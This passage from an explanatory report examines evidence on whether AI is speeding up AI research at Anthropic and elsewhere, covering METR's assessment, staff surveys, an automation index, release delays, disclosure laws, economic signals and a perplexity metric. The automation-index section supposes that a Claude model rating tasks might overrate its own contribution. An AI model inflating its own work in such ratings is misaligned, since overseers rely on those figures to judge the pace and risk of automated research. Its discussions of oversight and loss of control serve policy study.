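Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity is different from the pace of a whole company.

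People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a 2025 experiment in which METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI tools on each task. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, after adjusting for their original estimates.

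That result is now out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness, since the tools date from early 2025. The developers were also working on mature projects that they already knew well. The result is still an important reason to be cautious about self-reports, because even after doing the work, the developers were wrong about whether AI was helping them at all.

In February, METR (2026) described a follow-up study which suggested that newer tools were probably making developers faster, but METR considered its measurements unreliable. More developers were unwilling to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. This probably made the measured benefit too small. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they spent on each task. Random assignment is still the best way to isolate AI's effect on a task,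 but it gets harder to use when developers won't work without AI.

Survey results also depend on the question. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Part of the difference can come from work that people would otherwise skip. If AI lets a researcher make ten charts in the time she once needed for one, she is ten times as fast at making charts, but she may have needed only two of them.

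Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for claims like the one in its title. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour without getting tired, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author considered a gain of that size very unlikely with the models of the time. A survey using this definition would probably produce lower numbers than one asking how much faster people feel, and its answers would be easier to compare with company-wide progress.

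Still, the figure of 12 does not directly contradict METR's estimate. Under Cotra's square-root rule, making every researcher 12 times as productive would make methods improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress roughly 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. If staff had overstated their productivity by a factor of two, overall progress would still be about 1.7 to 2 times as fast. METR likewise found the surveys and interviews consistent with a doubling. Because answers that differ by a factor of two imply similar rates of overall progress, the polls can't narrow the estimate much.

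Anthropic's earlier survey had the same problem. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and said it is hard to get accurate answers to questions of this kind.

Measuring code output doesn't rely on people's impressions, but it can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the increase still meant coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR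 disagreed with his assumptions. If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, much of the apparent gain disappears.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index that measures how much of its AI research and development its models perform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. At AL4, Claude "leads," meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction with human oversight. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

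The index covers the company's actual work, which is an advantage over benchmarks. But a category such as "leads" can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose AI could do 65% of the steps in a typical task in February and 75% in August, and a task counted as AI-led once AI could do 70%. Many tasks would become AI-led within those six months, even though AI had improved only modestly at each one.

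Anthropic also used its own models to rate the tasks. A Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution, or leave out the human effort that made a task possible, such as a conversation in which a researcher realized what to try. If the company changed the rating model between February and August, that change could explain some of the increase. Human reviewers could check for these problems by rating a sample of the same tasks without knowing the month each came from.

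Even perfectly accurate ratings would not be enough to calculate the speed-up. With 26% of the work automated, the bottleneck formula would give a factor of only 1.35, but the index doesn't measure the time Claude saves on work it doesn't lead or the time people spend overseeing the work it does lead. The increase since February is good evidence that researchers are handing over larger pieces of work. It is consistent with METR's estimate of a doubling but adds little independent support for it.

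## Unreleased models and what outsiders cannot see

Much of METR's evidence from Anthropic concerned models that the company's customers had never used. A company can use a new model for its own research while still testing it, and may release it months later or never. Before any release, the model can help build its successor while outsiders judge the company by an older one.

### How much a delay can hide

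METR's report gave codenames to three recent models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The report appeared on November 5, so outsiders learned of Model 2 three to four months after its training ended. METR also listed a model from 2022 that Anthropic never released.

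The same delay hides more when progress is faster. If the pace of progress doubles, holding a model back for four months conceals what would once have taken eight. A company could therefore get further ahead of what the public knows without taking longer to release its models. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warned of such a widening gap in *When AI Builds AI*, a report that came out of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University.

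A change in the delay between finishing and releasing models also distorts the apparent pace of progress. Suppose Halden, the invented company, takes three months to release a finished model in January and six months by December. Over those 12 months, the public sees only nine months' worth of Halden's progress, so the apparent pace is three-quarters of the real one. If the real pace had doubled, it would look like a 1.5-fold increase. A company that cleared a backlog of finished models would appear to be progressing faster than it really was.

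The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, points out that AI companies can also run their models with vastly more computing power than outsiders can ("like 10,000x"). The same model can therefore do more inside the company than for a customer.

### Why the public trend looked steady

In spring 2026, an outsider had decent reasons to think nothing new was happening. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on April 16, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. However, Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models and dated the faster trend on its own index to early 2024. A careful reader could conclude that progress had sped up two years earlier and stayed at the new rate. METR's baseline for Anthropic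 starts in March 2024, so the speed-up METR found would be in addition to the earlier one.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, was harder to interpret. It scored about 161 on the company's own index, against 153 for Opus 4.6 two months before. *Over eight months of progress in two*, which read these scores off Anthropic's chart, estimated that a gain of that size had previously taken about six months. But Benjamin Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of the public index. The company's index included internal benchmarks, so outsiders could not easily tell which result to believe. Todd thought, reasonably given the public evidence, that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

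Anthropic's scores for its public models also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. Suppose Halden's index score has been rising by 15 points a year, and then its pace doubles. Six months later, its newest model is 7.5 points above the old trend, which is where a one-time jump of 7.5 points would also have put it. After 12 months, the doubled pace would put the newest model 15 points above the old trend, while the jump would still leave it only 7.5 points above. If Halden has released nothing since the sixth month, only its own staff can tell which of the two happened.

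Those later scores came from Anthropic's unreleased models. The scores made a one-time jump less plausible, although they raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Some of the best-informed outsiders had expected less acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

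### How information gets out

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised for revealing a lot that the company "did not have to disclose." The 186-page report for February to July came out on August 14. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, and Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. METR published its review of the automated research assessment on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15, the date of the models under review. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

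The previous report, published in February, had a similar delay. METR reviewed it in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also given METR a private supplement with some results from Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers of the public report did not have the supplement, although it contained some of the evidence most relevant to whether research was speeding up.

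A company can also choose when to publish figures. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, describes a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. The speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tom's Hardware notes that the report's figures were self-reported and unaudited, and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. One of the report's charts marks separately when staff got access to Mythos Preview and when Anthropic released it. Other companies could easily publish those two dates, which would let outsiders measure the delay between them directly.

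System cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models, are more regular. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.5. But a card mainly describes the model it accompanies, so even an accurate card can be out of date about the company as a whole. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 described the model as probably below the company's threshold for accelerated research. A day later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

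Anthropic made that announcement in a prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. In an earlier version, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A prospectus contains little technical evidence, but investors can sue over misleading statements in it, which gives the company a strong reason to be careful. A company that stays private doesn't have to file a prospectus.

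Outside evaluators get much better evidence and can publish quickly. METR published its assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, but the assessment did not include most of the key evidence.

Employees can describe what they see at work, usually in private. At the closed-door CSET workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Toner and colleagues did not publish his account until January 2026, and did not name him. Leaks can be faster, and some information about the tier of models that includes Mythos Preview got out that way. But leaks rarely include test scores that anyone can check or compare.

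### Two proposals for better reporting

Toner and colleagues concluded that public evidence about AI research automation was "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." They thought research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company. They recommended collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones, covering general capabilities, performance on AI research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. They also wanted governments to consider ways to make these indicators more visible.

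*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, also found that the forecasting field lacks "continuous, real-time insight into model capabilities." (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The review says annual assessments would be too slow if AI transformed the world in the late 2020s. It recommends that forecasters track several leading indicators in real time, including time horizons, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them.

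It also recommends that AI companies develop standardized ways to monitor automation now, in formats they could share later if they needed to coordinate. One of its suggested triggers for rethinking long timelines is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research, which only the companies can measure well.

The review acknowledges that no company has much reason to be the first to publish its automation rate, because doing so would help its rivals and might attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could make a joint commitment, or that a government could arrange an agreement to share information.

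### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI have begun to cover internal use, but none of the three main texts requires a company to say how fast its research is going.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers have to publish a report on an individual model only when they release it.

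The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through events such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A doubling in the pace of research does not meet that definition by itself, so a company could comply every quarter without mentioning it. Anthropic's recent models also finished training close enough together that two could finish between one summary and the next.

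SB 53's whistleblower protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on a training team who noticed that research had doubled in speed might not be covered.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it was not yet in force when Anthropic made its determination in November. The amended act closely follows California's approach but requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

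The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has more relevant requirements. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories must consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including how they have used it to develop other models. But the report is normally due when the company puts the model on the European market, so the AI Office may never receive a report on a model that a company uses only for its own research.

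Toner and colleagues likewise noted in January that the new transparency laws did not focus on indicators of research automation.

### The case for secrecy and the replies

Anthropic has reasons for secrecy besides protecting its profits. McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap was also about safety, because faster rivals would worsen the risks that concerned METR. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he called this a tradeoff and said the company was still weighing it. Hostile governments could also read a detailed public account, and a company that published one when its rivals did not would put itself at a disadvantage.

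This is a good argument for hiding research methods, but a weaker one for hiding the pace of progress. A rival can't copy a training method from a graph of dated test scores. Publishing the scores still carries some risk, because a rival might learn that it is behind and speed up. Anthropic evidently thought it could disclose at least some of this information, since it let METR include points for internal models in its public graph and give the months when their training finished.

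Confidential reports to governments could contain the more sensitive evidence, since officials don't compete with AI companies. thezvi wants Congress to read METR's full report and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Requiring companies to report regularly could show lawmakers a trend, which a single subpoena would not. Either way, the government would need people who could interpret the evidence, and Cotra doubted a small agency could do that fast enough. The government would also have to protect the reports from spies.

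Another option is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in an essay on September 12 and said METR would be suitable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he also supported giving independent evaluators access similar to employees', according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The six METR employees who received such access at Anthropic in October could learn about a new model months before its release, so the arrangement addresses both the delay and the secrecy.

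Anthropic chose to grant this access and can withdraw it. Evaluators at one company also can't see what its rivals are doing. METR's estimate fell when it included other developers' models, possibly because those developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Evaluators at several companies could check this explanation, but only if the companies let them measure the same things in the same way.

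## Compute, investment and economic data as outside evidence

Governments could collect some evidence about AI progress even if no AI company cooperated. Customs officers record chip imports, utilities meter data centers' power use, listed companies file quarterly accounts, and government bond prices are public. None of this measures AI research automation directly, and Sarma and colleagues warned that inferring automation from indirect signals would be far less reliable than monitoring it inside the companies.

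The table below sorts the main signals by when they would move relative to the start of a crunch period. The chip count comes from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and the power estimate from the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). Todd gave the revenue and chip rental figures in spring 2026. Most figures on the wider economy come from Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)*, and the adoption figure from the newsletter essay *AI anxiety*, both from early 2026.

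| Signal | When it would move | Recent value | Delay in the data | What else could cause it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | Before | About 500,000 at OpenAI in early 2025 | Months | Customer demand |
| Data-center power | Before | About 1.5% of world electricity in 2024 | Days at one site, a year or more for world totals | Customer demand, other computing |
| Capital spending | Before | About 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 | About six weeks after a quarter ends | Optimism, competition |
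| Real interest rates | Before, if investors foresee it | About 2% on ten-year US bonds in 2025 | None | Government borrowing, central banks |
| Chip rental prices | During | Up 30% in four months | Days | Shortages, customer demand |
| AI company revenue | During or after | Growing at an annual rate of 8x | About six weeks for listed companies | One company gaining market share |
| Hiring by AI companies | Unclear | No official series | Weeks, from job postings | New funding, new products |
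| Business adoption | After | Under 20% of US establishments | Weeks | Cheaper or easier tools |
| Productivity | After | Up about 1.9% in the US in 2025 | Months, then revisions | Investment, immigration policy |
| Employment | After | About 15,000 new US jobs a month in 2025 | About a week, then revisions | Immigration policy, weak demand |

### Chips, power and capital spending

Companies have to buy chips and build data centers before they can run large numbers of AI researchers, and that investment is hard to hide. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a training run of 10^27 operations, about a hundred times larger than those of GPT-4's generation, would occupy at least 200,000 chips for months. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run would need 280 megawatts, which a utility would certainly notice.

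The electric utility would not know what the chips were doing. By one estimate, OpenAI used 44% of its computing power in 2025 to run models for users. If Halden, the invented company, switched half of the chips serving its customers to research, its electricity bill would stay about the same.

National totals can also miss smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Capital spending mostly reflects what executives expect to need. It can be mistaken for an effect of AI, because building a data center adds to GDP before the AI inside it has made anyone more productive. The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centers and related investment produced 90% of US growth in early 2025. His estimate measures investment rather than productivity gains from AI, and it does not subtract imported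 chips.

### Better algorithms on the same hardware

The bigger problem is that progress can speed up without faster growth in computing power, because better methods get more out of the same chips. Suppose Halden normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods every year, a ninefold gain overall. To fit two years of progress into one, it would need an 81-fold gain. If its computing power still only triples, its methods have to become 27 times as efficient. An official who tracks Halden's computing power would see it triple, as it did the year before.

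The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a real example. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contestants made 82 improvements between May 2024 and 2026 that cut the training time on standardized hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. Larger models can also depart from the compute trend. According to Epoch's estimate in Transformer, OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than it used for its predecessor, because researchers had found ways to improve performance that needed less of it.

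Compute data would probably not have shown the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 either, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

Chip rental prices might reflect some of what chip counts miss. Todd argues that as AI improves, the price of computing power should approach the value of the work it can do. He estimates that a chip renting for about $2 an hour can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If better algorithms made those workers more useful, customers would bid up the rent. Rents had historically fallen by around 30% a year, so a 30% rise in four months was striking. But Todd also suggested a more ordinary explanation, that people had started using coding agents that could do a $30 task for 30 cents. A company that runs secret research on its own chips doesn't bid for them in the rental market, so that research wouldn't directly raise rents.

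Governments could also test released models on problems like the speedrun. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon," the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets, the agent achieves more. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run, starting from a record set in March 2026, and estimated horizons between zero and $3,300. The best two models made training about 1% and 1.5% faster.

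Those results are weak next to a 33-fold improvement, but the models started from code that people had already optimized heavily, and stronger models have come out since. The test is useful because outsiders can repeat it without waiting for a faster trend in new models. METR calls measuring through such trends "intrinsically a lagging metric," since the improvement shows up only once a finished model has it.

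### Revenue, agent spending and hiring

Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score, because customers have to pay. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The rising rate could reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total rather than faster growth at each company, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

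The growth rate of combined revenue can rise even if neither company's does. Suppose one company has $10 billion in revenue and triples it every year, while another has $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd saw this problem and wanted to know whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it was the larger company.

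Revenue also leaves out the use that matters most for a crunch period, which is the use of a company's models by its own researchers. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, up 62% from September, and that the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth in a year of 250 working days.

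A company might stop hiring researchers once agents could replace them, or hire more because agents had made each one more productive. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That suggests agents had become a substitute for some colleagues. But a hiring freeze could also follow a bad funding round, so observers would need other evidence besides job postings.

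### Why the wider economy comes last

AI research employs few people. Suppose the leading US companies have 5,000 researchers who cost $1 million each. That is $5 billion, or less than 0.02% of an economy of about $30 trillion. National accountants mostly value this kind of research at what it costs, so if the researchers got twice as much done on the same budget, GDP would not change.

AI will have a visible economic effect only after it is built into products and customers reorganize their work around them. *AI anxiety* compares this to electrification, which took decades to deliver its full benefits because factories had to be redesigned. Early spending on training and new processes can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The economist Charles Jones adds that when production needs many complementary parts, the slowest part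 limits total output.

Suppose AI takes over nearly all research at one company in January 2028. The company releases the resulting model in May, businesses spend the rest of the year adapting to it, and the first good productivity figures arrive in spring 2029. By then, on Cotra's default guess of 12 months, people would already have lost control.

Small markets can grow very fast without noticeably affecting economy-wide totals. Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, reported in November 2026 that purchases by AI agents had risen 80-fold in three months, but from a base so small that the rise had no noticeable effect on the wider economy. If agents had started with 0.001% of retail sales, an 80-fold rise would have brought them to only 0.08%.

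Economic data can also make AI's effects look larger than they are. The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employment grew by only 0.1%, which is roughly what one might expect if AI were replacing workers. But Mint notes that the gap had been at least that large in nearly a third of years since 1950. Tighter immigration policy had slowed the growth of the labor force, and much of the output growth was investment in AI infrastructure. *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, contrasts the 1.8% growth in US labor productivity in late 2025 with 0.2% growth in a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for how hard businesses are using their workers and machines.

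These statistics are still good enough for some decisions. Sarma and colleagues think workforce policy can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear, but safety and security measures should respond to new capabilities.

### What interest rates could reveal

Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, observes that people who regard AI as a normal technology tend to look at market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to industry insiders. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish tried to use market data to judge whether transformative AI was near. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023; EMH stands for efficient market hypothesis), they argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) would be high.

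The argument works for both good and bad outcomes. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save either. In a standard model,

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth, it would be 31%. If they instead expected a 10% yearly chance of extinction and ordinary growth, it would be 13%.

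Investors who are unsure would move rates much less. A bond that pays $100 in ten years is worth almost nothing to investors if by then people are either vastly richer or extinct. If investors saw a 10% chance of this, they would pay about 10% less for the bond, which would add only about one percentage point to its yearly yield. A 50% chance would add about seven points.

In January 2023, when the ten-year real yield on US government bonds was about 1.3%, Chow and his co-authors published their conclusion that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. By 2025 the yield was about 2%. On the simple calculation above, AI could explain the whole increase if investors had come to see a 7% chance of one of the extreme outcomes, but government deficits or central bank policy could explain it just as easily.

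Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. If bond investors concluded that explosive growth or extinction was as likely as not within ten years, they would demand a real yield of about 9%.

There are several good objections to using rates this way:

- If the gains go mostly to the owners of AI companies, workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down.
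- Money might be more valuable after an intelligence explosion, if it could buy things that don't exist yet or a lasting share of a much larger economy.
- An investor who expects extinction can profit only by borrowing and spending before it happens, so the people with the strongest views may not trade enough to move the market.
- Companies borrowing to build data centers can raise rates even if no lender expects explosive growth.

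A more basic problem is that interest rates depend on what investors know. If the best evidence sits in redacted reports and unreleased models, bond traders can't price it. A sudden jump of several percentage points without an obvious cause in inflation or public borrowing would deserve urgent attention. Low rates are much less informative, because traders could be well informed and calm or unaware of the evidence.

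### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used economic history, rather than market expectations, to examine whether improvements in computing could eventually make growth accelerate without limit. The answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as ordinary labor and equipment. If the price of computing halves and businesses buy more than twice as much of it, computing's share of spending rises. As that continues, computing, the fastest-improving part of the economy, comes to make up most of it, and growth speeds up. If businesses buy less than twice as much, computing's share shrinks and the slower-improving parts of the economy limit growth.

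Nordhaus derived several tests from this, including whether productivity growth was accelerating, whether capital's share of income was rising, and whether information technology's share of capital was rising. Most of the results were evidence against a singularity, and he concluded that it was not near.

Some newer evidence is closer to what Nordhaus was looking for. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history, while spending on AI has kept rising. But the productivity test still failed for 2025, because productivity growth of 1.9% was slightly below the long-run average. Nordhaus designed his tests for trends that take decades, so they would be poorly suited to detecting a period that might last a year.

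### Whether the public index sped up in 2026

Public indexes measure AI capabilities directly and need little or no help from the companies. Top scores on Epoch's index and OpenAI's version of it have been rising by about 14 to 16 points a year. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles roughly every four months at the current rate and grows seven- to ninefold in a year, while the index rises in a straight line. The same progress could therefore look like an explosion to someone tracking task lengths and steady to someone tracking the index.

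Todd saw possible signs of acceleration in spring 2026 in Mythos Preview, revenue and chip prices, but thought it was too early to tell. He thought the most plausible explanations for the Mythos result were a fluke or an unusually large training run that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating at that scale. He found it less plausible that the model had learned general skills that help with tasks of any length, or that AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster.

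He also gave more weight to Anthropic's index than to Epoch's, because he thought it contained more of the coding and agent tasks that matter for a feedback loop. But the estimate that put Mythos on Epoch's existing trend was converted from Anthropic's own scores, as his footnote explains, so the two results were not independent. Mythos looked like a jump compared with Anthropic's earlier models but like ordinary progress compared with the whole industry's. This would be expected if Anthropic had been behind and was catching up. A company that starts five points behind an industry rising 15 points a year, and catches up within 12 months, gains 20 points. Its pace looks a third faster that year, but the extra five points are a one-time gain.

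In his November essay, Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but attributes much of it to catching up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed. In September, Naam had pointed out that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks was about the same in July as over the first seven months of the year. He calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

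OpenAI's November figures weaken the first of those September points, since its agents' success on longer tasks roughly doubled between March and October. The second point is about whether AI would start a loop in which research keeps accelerating. AI could double the pace of research without starting one, and that would still matter to anyone planning for a crunch period.

Catching up also can't easily explain why Anthropic's later internal models stayed above its old trend. The pseudonymous post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart with different sets of models and suggests a compromise between the two views, with a large jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This fits the data fairly well and would mean both sides were partly right about Anthropic. For the industry as a whole, the public index shows a clear speed-up in 2024 and at most a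 small one since.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. That is a good reason to distrust reassuring forecasts, but it isn't evidence that progress accelerated. Someone who predicts a gain of ten points a year will be surprised by 15, even if the gain is 15 every year.

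### OpenAI's pretraining measure

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He wanted companies to publish how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and the measure, log-perplexity, is

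L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports models' scores on text from the company's codebase that it kept out of training. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones.

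This measure would reflect algorithmic progress that chip counts miss. It could also give earlier warning than public benchmarks, since a company can calculate it before finishing and releasing a model. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a wave of pretraining discoveries as soon as 2027. Such discoveries would improve the score whether people or AI made them.

For the same reason, it can't show how much of the improvement came from AI. OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, but the company attributed this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

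The perplexity score does not capture gains from later stages of training. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Reasoning models arrived during those years, and Epoch credits them with the acceleration on its index. In 2026, pretraining improved steeply, but the pace of the public index changed little. An official who followed only one of these measures could get the date of the acceleration wrong by two years.

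Comparing companies' losses is also difficult because they divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a document into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200, while another splits it into 200 tokens with a loss of 0.95 per token, for a total of 190. The second model predicts the document better despite its higher loss per token. Microsoft avoided this by using OpenAI's test data and the same way of dividing text, and reported 0.819 for its base model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might need to report loss per byte of text instead. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's curve might be a measurement artifact, though Zvi doubted it.

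Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the lowest possible score is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If it were 0.60, a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of the rest. So the curve would flatten even if the models were improving as fast as before.

Pachocki also wants companies to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that they would not cross until they could better monitor AI behavior. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of openly available models would accept a shared limit. Anthropic also may not be able to publish its scores yet. Zvi notes that it was in a legally restricted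 quiet period until December 14, after its share sale.

A government that only wanted to detect acceleration could require each company to run its new base models on the same secret text and report the results by date. It could then watch whether each company's own curve got steeper. The companies would not need to agree on a limit or have comparable scores.

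## Why experts draw different conclusions from the same results

Experts would still disagree even with better published data. Two careful people can disagree more after seeing the same test score, without either making a mistake. They may have started with different beliefs, disagree about how much they can infer from the score, or be answering different questions.

### How shared evidence can widen a gap

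Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × P(E | near) / P(E | far)

where E is the evidence, P(E | near) is the chance of seeing it if a crunch period is near, and P(E | far) is the chance of seeing it if one is far off. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

Two experts can treat a result in the same way and still end up further apart, because they started with different estimates. Suppose a result is three times as likely if the start of a crunch period is near than if it isn't. A skeptic who thought there was a 10% chance that the start was near had odds of 1 to 9. Tripling them gives 3 to 9, or 25%. A believer who started at 60% goes from odds of 3 to 2 to odds of 9 to 2, or 82%. The gap between them grows from 50 percentage points to 57.

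More evidence of the same strength would eventually bring their estimates together. After four such results, the skeptic would be at 90% and the believer above 99%. But at one result per quarter, that would take a year, which is Cotra's default guess for the length of the whole crunch period. The results also have to be independent. Someone who reads METR's study of Anthropic and then three essays about it has seen only one piece of evidence.

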